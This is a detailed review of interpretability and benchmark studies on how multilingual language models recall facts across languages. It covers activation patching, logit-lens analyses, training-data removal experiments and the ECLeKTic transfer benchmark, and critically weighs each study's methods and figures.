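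A harder test would use words whose opposites don't match across languages. English "old" can be the opposite of "young" or "new", while Chinese usually has 老 for people and 旧 for things. If a researcher inserted the English features for "old" into a Chinese prompt, the model's answer would show whether those features represent one of these meanings or a mixture of both. Rare adjectives that span several tokens would test the early stage, where Harrasse and colleagues found Arabic at a disadvantage.

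The transcoders also account for only part of each computation. Harrasse and colleagues report scores of 0.75 to 0.8 for how fully their features stand in for the original layers. A cross-layer transcoder can make several steps look like one, because its features write directly to many later layers. These problems affect the details of the graphs more than the results of the swaps in Claude, because the swaps changed the output of the original model.

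Finding an opposite takes little reasoning, and the prompt supplies the starting word, so a model that succeeds at this task may still fail at longer ones. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, point out that when a question combines several facts, a model may answer it correctly in English but fail in another language. The model could be missing one of the facts in that language, or have it but be unable to retrieve it.

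## Recalling a fact in different languages

Fierro and colleagues, who objected that earlier circuit comparisons covered only syntax, investigated where language enters the recall of facts in three multilingual models.

XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only models, which read the prompt and predict the next token with a single stack of layers. The other model, mT5 (3.7 billion), is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder reads the whole input, and its decoder generates the answer using the encoder's output. The facts were in English, Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew, Persian and Arabic. Only mT5's training text covered all eleven languages.

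### The three steps of recall

Earlier research by Geva and colleagues had divided factual recall in English models into three steps:

1. *Enrichment.* At the last token of the subject, "France", the early layers add related information, such as the country's capital and language.
2. *Propagation.* Attention carries the relation ("capital") and then the subject's information to the last token of the prompt, "is".
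3. *Extraction.* Attention heads at the last token select the piece of information that fits the relation, "Paris".

Fierro and colleagues looked for each step in the multilingual models. To test enrichment, they added random noise to the subject and restored parts of the original computation. Restoring the early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token helped EuroLLM and mT5 recover the answer, as it does in the English model GPT-2 XL, but didn't help XGLM.

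They then blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject hurt recall most in the later layers, with a similar pattern across languages. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt hurt recall from the early layers to the late ones, so it wasn't clear that the relation reached the last token before the subject did, as it does in English models.

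Extraction varied more by language. In most languages, the feed-forward layers of XGLM and EuroLLM often produced the answer before any attention layer did, but in English, attention layers did most of the extraction. A model can therefore go through the same steps in two languages and still use different components for the last step.

### Patching an English prompt into another language

To find out what the last token carries at each layer, Fierro and colleagues copied its residual stream vector from an English prompt into a second prompt at the same layer. They did this with three kinds of pairs:

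| What differs | English prompt | Second prompt | What the answer reveals about the copied vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation and subject | "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin": it carries the relation but not the answer. "Paris": it carries the answer |
| Language and subject | "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") | "Berlin", in English: it carries the output language but not the answer. "París": it carries the answer but not the language |
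| Language and relation | "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is") | "París": it carries the relation but not the language. "French": it carries the language but not the relation |

If the model gives the second prompt's normal answer, such as "German" in the top row, the patch has changed nothing that matters.

With two English prompts, patches in the middle layers often produced "Berlin", and patches in later layers produced "Paris". At the last token, the model therefore represents what to look up before it represents the answer.

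When the prompts differed in language and subject, the model often gave the second prompt's answer in English, but almost never the first prompt's answer in Spanish. The vector must therefore carry the instruction to answer in English before it carries "Paris". With the English vector, the model retrieved "Berlin" from "Alemania", so its representation of the subject in the Spanish prompt must be usable for an English answer.

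The pair about France's capital and official language tests whether the copied vector carries the relation without the output language. The results imply that it must carry the relation "capital", which the model then applies to "Francia" and expresses in Spanish as "París". Because both prompts are about France, the model could also give this answer if the vector already contained the concept of Paris and lacked only a language. But then "París" should also have been common when the second prompt was about Germany, and it was rare.

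These are the results for EuroLLM, with the Spanish examples standing in for the equivalent answers in each language:

| Second language | Subjects differ: "Berlin" | Subjects differ: "París" | Relations differ: "París" | Relations differ: "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 34.2% | 5.0% | 41.7% | 2.8% |
| Vietnamese | 16.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| Turkish | 25.4% | 0.2% | 56.9% | 4.5% |
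| Russian | 63.5% | 4.6% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
| Ukrainian | 62.5% | 6.9% | 66.0% | 2.3% |
| Korean | 75.7% | 0.1% | 71.4% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 65.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 0.8% |

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subjects and relations are largely language-independent, while extraction depends on the language. Similar spelling can't explain this, because the effect was strongest in Korean, which has its own script. But the effect varied widely between languages, and in Spanish only about a third of pairs gave the English answer that the conclusion predicts. Vietnamese, which wasn't part of EuroLLM's training, is an exception to the order of relation and language.

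The probabilities support the idea of a shared relation. When both prompts asked for a capital, using an English vector from the middle layers of XGLM or EuroLLM usually did little to lower the probability of the correct answer in the other language. In some languages, it made that answer more likely than the language's own vector did.

Fierro and colleagues describe the last token's vector as a *function vector*, meaning one that makes the model perform a particular operation on whatever the context contains. Here, the operation is something like "find the capital and give it in English". XGLM and EuroLLM encode the relation in this vector first, then the language, and then apply the operation to the subject.

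mT5 picks up the relation and the language at the same time. When the subjects differed, 20 to 38 per cent of pairs gave the English "Berlin", but when the relations differed, at most 6 per cent gave "París". Fierro and colleagues suggest that this comes from the architecture, because the decoder can access the encoder's finished output at every layer and so does not have to collect them at different times. They leave open whether mT5 represents the relation and the language separately.

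### The order in recall and in translation

Dumas and colleagues found that when Llama 2 translates a word, information about the output language reaches the last token before information about the concept does. In factual recall, information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the language. Fierro and colleagues reconcile these results by treating the last token's representation as a function vector in both tasks. In translation, the function is to translate into a particular language, so the output language is part of the task.

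The translation experiment also couldn't have revealed an earlier stage in which the model represents the task, because every prompt asked for a translation. Copying a vector that carried only "translate" from one prompt to another would have changed nothing. Both studies found that the content of the answer comes last.

### What the patches leave open

Fierro and colleagues copied vectors only from English prompts. Their experiment shows that an English function vector works on a Korean prompt, but it didn't test whether a Korean one works on an English or Turkish prompt. A model trained on a lot of English might build its best function vectors in English, so sharing could look weaker when the vectors come from other languages.

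They also analysed only correct answers, which leaves out any fact that the model can recall in English but not in the other language. Researchers have to study a model's mistakes to learn why it gives different answers in different languages. EuroLLM got 2,332 facts right in English but 308 in Korean, so the 991 English–Korean pairs with different subjects can involve no more than 308 Korean facts. It got 42 right in Japanese, which they excluded from the main analysis along with Hebrew and Persian.

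### Errors in the last layers

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, studied facts that a model gets right in English and wrong in another language. Their dataset, KLAR, has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, with prompts such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of these languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. They checked the whole answer because the first token can be misleading. For example, BLOOM placed an Antarctic mountain in South America when prompted in Chinese. The Chinese names of the two continents begin with the same character, so checking only the first token could make this wrong answer look right.

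The logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, shows how the correct answer ranks at each layer in English and in the language of the prompt. When LLaMA2 answered correctly, both ranks improved from about layer 12. From layer 28, the English word fell back while the word in the prompt's language continued to rise. In BLOOM, these changes began at layers 15 and 19.

Wang and colleagues also compared the last token's vectors across languages for prompts about the same fact, prompts with the same relation but different answers, and prompts with different relations. In LLaMA2, vectors for different relations moved apart at around layer 9, and vectors for different answers from layer 12. Vectors for the same fact in different languages stayed similar until layer 28. They conclude that the models process the relation, then the answer, and adapt to the output language only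 at the end.

They attribute the errors to a failure in this last stage. When asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" as its leading candidate in the middle layers but answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. On average, the correct answer rose in the middle layers for failed prompts too, until a wrong answer overtook it near the end.

Wang and colleagues call the language transition the main point of failure, but they don't report how many errors occur there. An average rank could combine some prompts where the model retrieved the fact perfectly with others where it never did. Their individual examples are clear, but don't establish how common these errors are.

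To repair the errors, they replaced the last layers with a linear shortcut:

final state ≈ βWh + b

Here h is the vector at layer 30 in LLaMA2 or layer 21 in BLOOM. W and b come from 25 correctly answered prompts per relation, and β is a scaling factor. Each language has its own shortcut, which is the same for all relations.

| Model | Original accuracy | With the shortcut | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
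| LLaMA2-7B | 71.47% | 76.08% | 72.26% |
| BLOOM-560M | 43.24% | 51.67% | 31.73% |

The shortcut reduces errors by about 16 per cent in LLaMA2 and 15 per cent in BLOOM, which is less than one would expect if it fixed the cause of most errors.

The English results also complicate the explanation. English should benefit least if the shortcut mainly repaired the switch out of an English-like space, but English accuracy rose by 11.43 percentage points in BLOOM, the largest gain of any language, and by 3.65 in LLaMA2. The shortcut may instead bypass late layers that sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one in any language. It also begins two layers after the switch does, so it can't replace the whole transition. And because Wang and colleagues tested it on the full dataset, the results include the prompts they derived it from.

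### Answers that never appear in English

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tested Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model, on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The facts covered ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument. In the five other languages besides English, the model answered 508 of 2,385 prompts correctly, or 21.3 per cent.

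At layer 21, the logit lens showed the correct English answer as the top token for 407 of the 1,877 errors (21.7 per cent). The researchers attribute these errors to the conversion from English into the prompt's language. They conclude that the model failed to retrieve the answer in the other 1,470 cases (78.3 per cent), where the correct English answer was not the top token.

The split depends heavily on the layer. Lu and colleagues report the counts for layers 20 to 27, including these:

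| Layer | Errors with the English answer at the top | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 225 | 12.0% |
| 21 | 407 | 21.7% |
| 22 | 460 | 24.5% |
| 25 | 462 | 24.6% |
| 26 | 957 | 51.0% |

The sharp rise at layer 26 could overstate how many facts the model retrieves that late. Any token that forms part of the English answer counts as a match, even a short fragment. This close to the output, a match could also mean that the model is about to give the correct answer in English instead of the expected language.

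A missing English word also does not always mean that retrieval failed. For 123 of the 508 correct answers, about a quarter, the English answer was not ranked first at layer 21. The model can evidently reach the right Spanish or Japanese word without ranking the English one first at that layer, so the 78.3 per cent probably includes some errors that were not retrieval failures.

#### Improving the conversion

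The model was much better at translating the answers than at recalling them. When Lu and colleagues gave it the English answer and asked for a translation, it was right 56.1 per cent of the time. Both tasks relied on the feed-forward layers from layer 22 onwards, but neuron activity was only moderately similar between them (cosine similarity of about 0.5).

The researchers therefore calculated a direction that separates the two tasks:

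translation vector = average state for translation prompts − average state for recall prompts

They added this vector to the last token at layer 21 of each recall prompt. Among prompts where the model had found the English answer, the average share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6 to 67.7 per cent. The same vector worked for all the languages, so separate corrections seem unnecessary.

#### Improving the retrieval

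Lu and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine the step before the answer. At layer 16, it showed a word for the relation, such as "religion", at the last token of 43.3 per cent of English prompts but only 32.7 per cent of prompts in other languages. They then removed the five attention heads that matter most for each relation in English. In other languages, this lowered accuracy on prompts the model normally answered correctly but had little effect on those it normally got wrong. The model apparently uses the same heads in other languages when it answers correctly, and uses them less when it fails.

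To activate these heads, they averaged the model's state over prompts that began with five solved examples, and added the resulting "recall vector" at layer 3. On prompts that they had not used to build the vectors, the average results outside English were:

| Intervention | English answer found | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 20.1% |
| Translation vector | 33.5% | 31.5% |
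| Recall vector | 51.6% | 39.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 41.2% |

Chinese improved the most, from 2.4 per cent correct to 41.8 per cent with both vectors. The recall vector accounts for most of the combined gain, which supports the view that retrieval is the larger problem in this model. Using both vectors also worked better than having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, but fine-tuning produced higher accuracy overall.

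But the recall vector also raised accuracy in English, from 61.3 to 72.2 per cent, so it may do something more general than connect other languages to an English mechanism. The solved examples may indicate what kind of answer should come next, which would help in any language.

Some prompts made it particularly hard to tell whether a model had failed to recall a fact. The Korean prompt for classifying an animal is a complete sentence meaning "Elephants are biologically classified", and the Japanese one also reads as finished, so a model has little reason to continue either with "mammal". Animal classification accounts for 47 of the 477 facts, so part of the apparent failure to recall facts in Korean and Japanese may be a reasonable response to the prompt. Putting five solved examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors.

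### Questions that combine two facts

To answer "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?", a model must first recall that the actor is American and then recall the capital of the United States. Sun and colleagues used such questions to test whether a model that fails in one language lacks the facts or can't access them.

They translated 82,020 questions from English into seven languages and mainly studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To trace the circuits, they used attribution patching, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each activation patch instead of running every patch separately. They started from the answer and worked backwards through the neurons and attention heads that influenced it.

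The same neurons often mattered in several languages. For example, one in layer 21 responded to the United States, and one in layer 24 responded to Washington, D.C. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Removing the top 40 heads reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random heads had little effect.

The model answered the question about Anna Faris with "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. Sun and colleagues report that one attention head picked up information from the "America" neurons in English but from the "Canada" neurons in Italian. When they strengthened the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the Italian answer changed to "Washington". They conclude that the knowledge is present but the attention heads fail to route it correctly.

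This intervention shows that the model can name Washington in Italian once it has been given the United States, but not that it can connect Anna Faris to the United States, because the researchers supplied that step. The Italian answer also contains a second mistake that choosing the wrong country doesn't explain, since Toronto isn't Canada's capital.

To repair this, they fine-tuned only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.34 to 18.64 per cent, and languages other than Japanese improved too. Fine-tuning the whole model slightly lowered the average and badly damaged performance on general tests, while fine-tuning only the heads mostly preserved that performance.

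A control experiment makes the diagnosis less certain. Tuning the 100 *least* important heads raised the average to 17.58 per cent, a gain about two thirds as large as that from tuning the 40 most important heads. Much of the improvement therefore came from practice on such questions rather than from correcting the heads that supposedly cause the errors. The training made the model better at combining facts but did not close the gap between most languages. English improved by 4.39 percentage points, more than any language except Japanese, and its lead over Italian grew from about 3 points to more than 5.

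#### Failures when the model knows both facts

*Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests more cleanly whether the facts are inaccessible. It studies Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, it keeps only questions whose component questions the model could both answer separately in that language. It also excludes questions the model could answer without all the information, since those answers might be guesses.

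Even so, Llama answered only 34.7 per cent of the combined questions correctly in Korean, almost the same as in English (35.2 per cent). In the other three languages, it answered between 29.7 and 33.3 per cent correctly. Of the 4,639 questions it got wrong in Korean, it got only 519 right in English. Once the model knows the individual facts, most of its difficulty is in combining them, whatever the language.

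Kim and colleagues then looked for attention heads that carry the intermediate answer, such as the country, towards the final one. They found a group that matters in all five languages, with 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, and other groups, some smaller and some larger, that are specific to one language. The language-specific groups hardly overlapped, with an average Jaccard index of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. However, the method makes a low overlap more likely, because the researchers removed the heads common to all five languages before they compiled the separate lists.

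Doubling the output of the common heads corrected many of the questions that a model had answered in English but not in another language:

| Model | Korean | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | Average | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.0% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 36.9% | 45.3% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.0% | 31.7% | 12.0% | 34.8% | 25.3% | 5.4% |

Unlike strengthening the "America" neurons, this intervention doesn't give the model any part of the answer, so it is the best evidence here that a model can have the facts it needs in a language and fail to use them. But every prompt kept the names of people and other starting points in English, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures to recognise a name in Korean or Japanese script.

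The cause of the failures is still unclear. Kim and colleagues describe the common heads as under-weighted, but the heads' outputs were about as large on failed questions as on successful ones. The outputs may instead point in the wrong direction, which would be closer to the misrouting Sun and colleagues describe.

### Why the explanations differ

Fierro and colleagues found that the output language reaches the last token earlier than the answer does. Wang and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, found that the model adapts the answer to that language at the end. The difference may come from the methods, since patching can detect an instruction to answer in Spanish as soon as the later layers can act on it, whereas the logit lens detects the language of the answer itself.

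A model could receive the instruction to use Spanish, retrieve Paris in a form that looks English through the lens, and then convert it to "París". That order would fit all three studies, as well as the result of Harrasse and colleagues, who changed the output language by altering a few features in the final layers. But whether the intermediate form looks English depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found mostly English words in LLaMA2's middle layers, but a mixture of European languages in BLOOM's.

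The disagreement about where errors arise comes more from which errors the researchers counted. Wang and colleagues excluded facts that the model gets wrong in English, which removes many retrieval failures, while Lu and colleagues included those facts. Lu and colleagues' model answered 61.3 per cent of the English test prompts correctly, so it probably couldn't recall about 185 of the 477 facts even in English. Those facts could account for up to about 925 errors across five other languages.

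If all of them were among the 1,470 errors without an English answer at layer 21, about 545 would remain for facts the model can recall in English, which is still more than the 407 errors attributed to conversion. The choice of errors therefore explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all. This estimate assumes that the test prompts are representative, and it is subject to the problems with reading a single layer.

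The models and prompts could explain the rest. LLaMA2 answered 71 per cent of its prompts correctly, and each prompt ended with "The answer is:", which makes it obvious what should follow. Llama 3.2 3B answered 21 per cent correctly outside English, and its prompts were less clear. Lu and colleagues also tested their vectors on KLAR and on Qwen 2.5 3B, and accuracy rose in most languages, but they don't report how the errors split in those tests. Splitting LLaMA2's errors on the KLAR prompts would show whether the late conversion causes most of them.

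Sun and colleagues' claim that inconsistencies don't come from a lack of knowledge is broader than any of this evidence supports. A model that answers correctly in English must have stored the fact in some form, but it may not have connected it to the subject's name in another language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that a fact's frequency in the training text is the main influence on whether a model learns it, and that transfer between languages is limited. If a rare fact appears only in English text, the recall heads may have nothing to retrieve on a Korean prompt, even when strengthened.

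## Whether a fact learned in one language can be used in another

Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of France in both English and Spanish. It may have learned the fact once and used it in both languages, or learned it separately from text in each. Researchers can't tell these cases apart with most consistency tests, because they usually translate English questions about well-known subjects that also appear in the training text for the other languages.

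Patching doesn't show whether a fact crossed from one language to another either. EuroLLM retrieved "Berlin" from the Spanish word "Alemania", but it could have learned the link between Germany and Berlin from Spanish text. To test whether a fact crossed over, researchers need to know what text the model was trained on in each language. They can then remove the fact from one language's training text and check whether the model can still produce it in that language.

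### Removing facts from the Persian training text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ran this experiment on a small model with 572 million parameters. The model had already been trained on about 187 billion tokens of English. They trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English to keep it from losing what it had learned. Persian is a demanding choice because it uses a different script from English and shares almost no vocabulary with it.

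After this training, the model could answer a question in Persian by using a fact it had learned in English, using one it had learned from the Persian text, or guessing from a cue, such as a Persian name that suggests an Iranian city. Oji and colleagues tried to block the last two options.

They chose 500 facts, of which 386 concern globally prominent subjects, such as Albert Einstein, and 114 concern subjects from the Persian-speaking world. They then trained separate models on different versions of the Persian text:

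- *Co-occurrence removal* deletes sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton, where he died.
- *Subject removal* deletes every sentence that mentions the subject.
- *Template replacement* swaps those sentences for neutral ones that contain only the subject's name.
- *Random removal* deletes a similar amount of text but keeps every sentence that mentions one of the subjects or objects.

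To limit guessing, the researchers had the model choose among five answers, with four wrong but plausible "hard distractors". When the question was about a capital, these included the country's largest city other than the capital and the capitals of neighbouring countries. For comparison, the researchers also used distractors drawn at random from other facts of the same kind.

The *transfer score* is the percentage of facts a model gets right in Persian among those it gets right in English. The last column below gives its Persian accuracy on the facts it gets wrong in English:

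| Persian training text | Transfer score, hard distractors | Transfer score, random distractors | Facts wrong in English, hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 33.7% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 59.7% | 70.7% | 32.1% |
| Random removal | 61.6% | 70.4% | 30.1% |
| Co-occurrence removal | 48.9% | 61.7% | 30.1% |
| Subject removal | 39.9% | 49.9% | 24.4% |
| Template replacement | 35.6% | 41.4% | 19.7% |

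Random removal did not lower scores, so the lower scores in the other conditions come from losing the facts and not from having less text. Co-occurrence removal left some of the facts in the text, probably because the subject and object often appear in neighbouring sentences. The model still gave the right Persian answer for 30.1 per cent of the facts it got wrong in English. With subject removal, that figure fell to the level of a model that had never seen Persian, so Oji and colleagues treat subject removal as their main test.

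The score of 39.9 per cent overstates how many facts carried over, because the model with no Persian training scored 27.5 per cent. If that is the rate of successful guessing, the share of facts that transferred is:

(39.9 − 27.5) / (100 − 27.5) ≈ 17 per cent

The same calculation gives 44 per cent for the full text, which includes facts learned directly from Persian. These are rough estimates. The true share may be somewhat higher because some of the model's English answers were also guesses.

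A model trained only on Persian had a transfer score of 39.0 per cent, so the score alone doesn't prove transfer. The difference between a model's Persian accuracy on facts it gets right in English and on those it gets wrong in English is more informative. This difference was 15.5 percentage points with subject removal, 6.0 for the Persian-only model and 3.4 for the English-only model. If some facts were just easier to guess in any language, the two single-language models should have shown a difference similar to the one with subject removal. Some facts therefore transferred from English to Persian, though not many.

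Subject removal may also make transfer harder than it normally is, because a model trained without Einstein's name in Persian has to recognise it from the spelling alone. Template replacement was meant to solve this by supplying the name without the facts, but it lowered the score, perhaps because the repetitive sentences taught the model a shallow representation of the name. For names that appear in ordinary Persian training text, the transfer score probably lies between the 39.9 per cent for subject removal and the 48.9 per cent for co-occurrence removal.

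#### General and Persian-related facts

With subject removal and hard distractors, the transfer score was 41.5 per cent for general facts and 25.0 per cent for Persian-related ones. The second figure is based on only 24 facts, which were all the model got right in English out of 114 (21.1 per cent). It also got six of those right in Persian. Since random guessing among five answers would get about 20 per cent right, the model may not have known even those 24.

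The model had probably not learned the Persian-related facts in English. The median Persian-related subject appears only 284 times in the English text, compared with about 196,000 times for the median general subject. The gap therefore doesn't show that Persian-related facts are harder to transfer once learned.

With random distractors, the model scored higher on Persian-related facts than on general ones (55.2 against 48.7 per cent). It could do well by matching a Persian name to an Iranian city, so this easier test alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

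Transfer scores rose with the number of times the subject appeared in English. They were close to the guessing rate for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and reached 46 to 51 per cent for those with 100,000 to 10 million. But among subjects with 1 million to 10 million mentions, the model trained on the full Persian text scored 82 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the model trained with the subjects removed. Oji and colleagues conclude that strong coverage in English is "necessary but not sufficient" for transfer. Even very heavy coverage in English didn't make a fact reliably available in Persian. This is more interesting than the need for coverage, which is expected because a model can't transfer what it hasn't learned. It isn't clear whether the result also holds for larger models or for languages that share a script.

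### How far frequency explains recall

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* follows OLMo-7B, a mostly English model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The researchers left the training text unchanged and counted, for each fact and language, the documents that mention both the subject and the object.

After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. A model may therefore recall more facts in English than in Korean mainly because they appear more often in English in its training data. But a correlation with the probability of recall describes groups of facts, and it can be high even if individual facts are hard to predict.

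The researchers also tested how well frequency predicts individual answers. For each language, they chose the frequency cut-off that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. Predictions based on this cut-off were right for 60 per cent of facts in Spanish and 84 per cent in Greek, with the other languages in between. The high figures overstate how well frequency predicts recall, because in a language where the model usually fails, always predicting failure would also be right for most facts.

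In each language other than English, the model correctly recalled between 134 and 384 facts that fell below the cut-off. The researchers attribute these mainly to transfer from English. Many involve relations with few possible answers, such as a place's continent or a person's religion. In languages with non-Latin scripts, they also include the instruments musicians play and the manufacturers of products. Languages in the Latin script benefited across more relations, including citizenship, probably because many names look alike. "Bulgaria", for instance, is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

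The model's internal states for these prompts also matched those for the English versions more closely than they did for rare facts it got wrong. This fits with transfer but isn't conclusive. There are only a few continents, so the model could guess many answers from the sound or spelling of a name, and Oji and colleagues found that such cues considerably inflate scores. The counts are also unreliable where languages share spellings, because a document that mentions "France" and "Paris" could be in English or French. The researchers themselves say that causal claims would require control over the training text.

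The model mostly learned the rare facts early in training. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, it could recall over 60 per cent of them within the first 20,000 steps, and further training helped little. Recall in Latin-script languages kept improving for longer.

### Facts documented in one language

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't remove or count the facts in it. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia as a substitute in *ECLeKTic*. They wrote 384 questions about articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia. Human annotators checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages.

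The benchmark has two scores. *Overall success* is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the original language and the language being tested. The *transfer score* is the same percentage, but counts only questions that the model gets right in the original language, as in the Persian experiment. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success (41.6 per cent), with a transfer score of 65.0 per cent. GPT-4o's transfer score was slightly higher, at 67.0 per cent, while four small open models scored between 17.2 and 40.3 per cent.

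These scores depend on the assumption that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. If a model's training text included Italian news articles about Tobias Meister, for example, its correct Italian answer would wrongly count as transfer. The true transfer rate could therefore be lower than the scores.

#### Scores of newer models

Two months after the paper, Goldman and Shaham (2025) reported in a Google Research post that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 52.6 per cent overall success and a transfer score of 77.0 per cent. But a higher transfer score doesn't always mean that a model is better at using facts learned in one language to answer in another.

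Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, argue that the transfer score also rises when a model gets better at the original questions. A model that answered every question correctly half the time in every language would treat all languages equally, but its transfer score would be only 50 per cent, because an answer that was right in German would have only an even chance of being right in Italian. If the model became more reliable in all languages, its transfer score would rise even though it had treated them equally all along.

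To correct for this, they asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a line:

success rate in the other language ≈ HAT × success rate in the original language

HAT, or "Hardness Adjusted Transfer", is 1 when a model does as well in the other language as in the original. The transfer score rose from 53.5 per cent in the smaller version of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model to 61 per cent in the larger one, but HAT stayed at about 0.82. The larger model knew more facts but was no better at using them in another language. Goldman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5, where the transfer score largely levelled off at 14 billion parameters while overall success continued to rise.

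Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models on ECLeKTic, maths problems and general academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an average HAT of 0.89 over the three benchmarks, compared with 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers found clear progress over time on maths and academic questions, but describe progress on ECLeKTic as "stalled". HAT is noisy, with margins of roughly 10 to 30 per cent, so it could miss a modest improvement. Newer models had a median HAT of 0.97 on maths, so they reason almost equally well in the languages tested, but they still fail to recall many facts across those languages.

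#### Adding hints to the question

Goldman and colleagues tried to find out what was missing when a model failed. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly informative hints:

| Added to the question | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| The name of the original language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
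| The original language and the article's title in it | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The relevant passage in the original language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

When given the passage, the model could read one language and answer in another with almost no difficulty. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, found much the same in newer closed models. When only one of two supplied Wikipedia articles contained a fact, these models used it about equally well whether or not the question was in that article's language. The main difficulty on ECLeKTic is therefore recalling the fact.

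### Recovering facts by prompting through other languages

The modest gains from naming the language or the article suggest that some of the missing facts are in the model but the question doesn't bring them out. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested this by having models work through a question in another language before answering in the original one. They didn't retrain the models or give them any documents. Their main results on ECLeKTic were:

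| How the model answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Directly | 38.4% |
| After reasoning in the question's language | 44.6% |
| Through English | 47.6% |
| Through the fact's original language, named by the researchers | 51.0% |
| Through the language the model thinks most likely to cover the subject | 53.1% |
| Thirteen attempts in the question's language, combined | 50.6% |
| Thirteen attempts through languages the model chooses, combined | 59.3% |

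In one example, the model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied law. It made a plausible but wrong guess, the University of Buenos Aires, when it worked through English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it worked through Spanish.

The largest gain, from 38.4 to 59.3 per cent, is about 21 percentage points, but only part of it comes from changing language. Thirteen attempts in the question's language raised accuracy by 12.2 points, which leaves 8.7 points for the use of other languages. With single attempts, choosing a language raised accuracy by a similar amount, 8.5 points, over reasoning in the question's language.

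These gains show that the model fails partly because it can't always access what it has stored. Changing language wouldn't help it produce an obscure fact more often if it hadn't stored anything about it. How many more facts could be recovered is less certain. At least one of the thirteen attempts through chosen languages was right for 81.7 per cent of questions, but Diskind and colleagues warn that this figure is optimistic, since thirteen attempts also give a model thirteen chances to guess.

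The problem also occurs with facts available in the question's language. Diskind and colleagues also used a set of facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. The same thirteen-attempt method raised accuracy on these facts from 54.6 to 75.0 per cent, about as much as on ECLeKTic. Apparently, a fact can be easier to recall through another language even when the model's training data included it in the question's language.

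### Names as a link to stored facts

A model may use the same procedure to recall facts in two languages and still be unable to recall the same facts in both. To recall where Stiglitz studied, a model has to turn his name into an internal state that leads to what it learned about him. It could use the same attention heads for questions in Spanish and Japanese and still fail in Japanese because the Japanese spelling of his name doesn't produce that state.

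The effect of script suggests that transfer often fails because the model doesn't recognise a name. Averaged over the 20 models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, HAT on ECLeKTic was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different ones. For maths problems, where the model doesn't need to recognise an obscure name, the two values were almost identical (0.90 and 0.89). The article titles in the hint experiment may have helped because they often give the subject's name in its original spelling.

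Oji and colleagues have published their models, so researchers could test this. They could take the model that never saw Einstein's name in Persian and insert its internal state for his English name into a Persian prompt.
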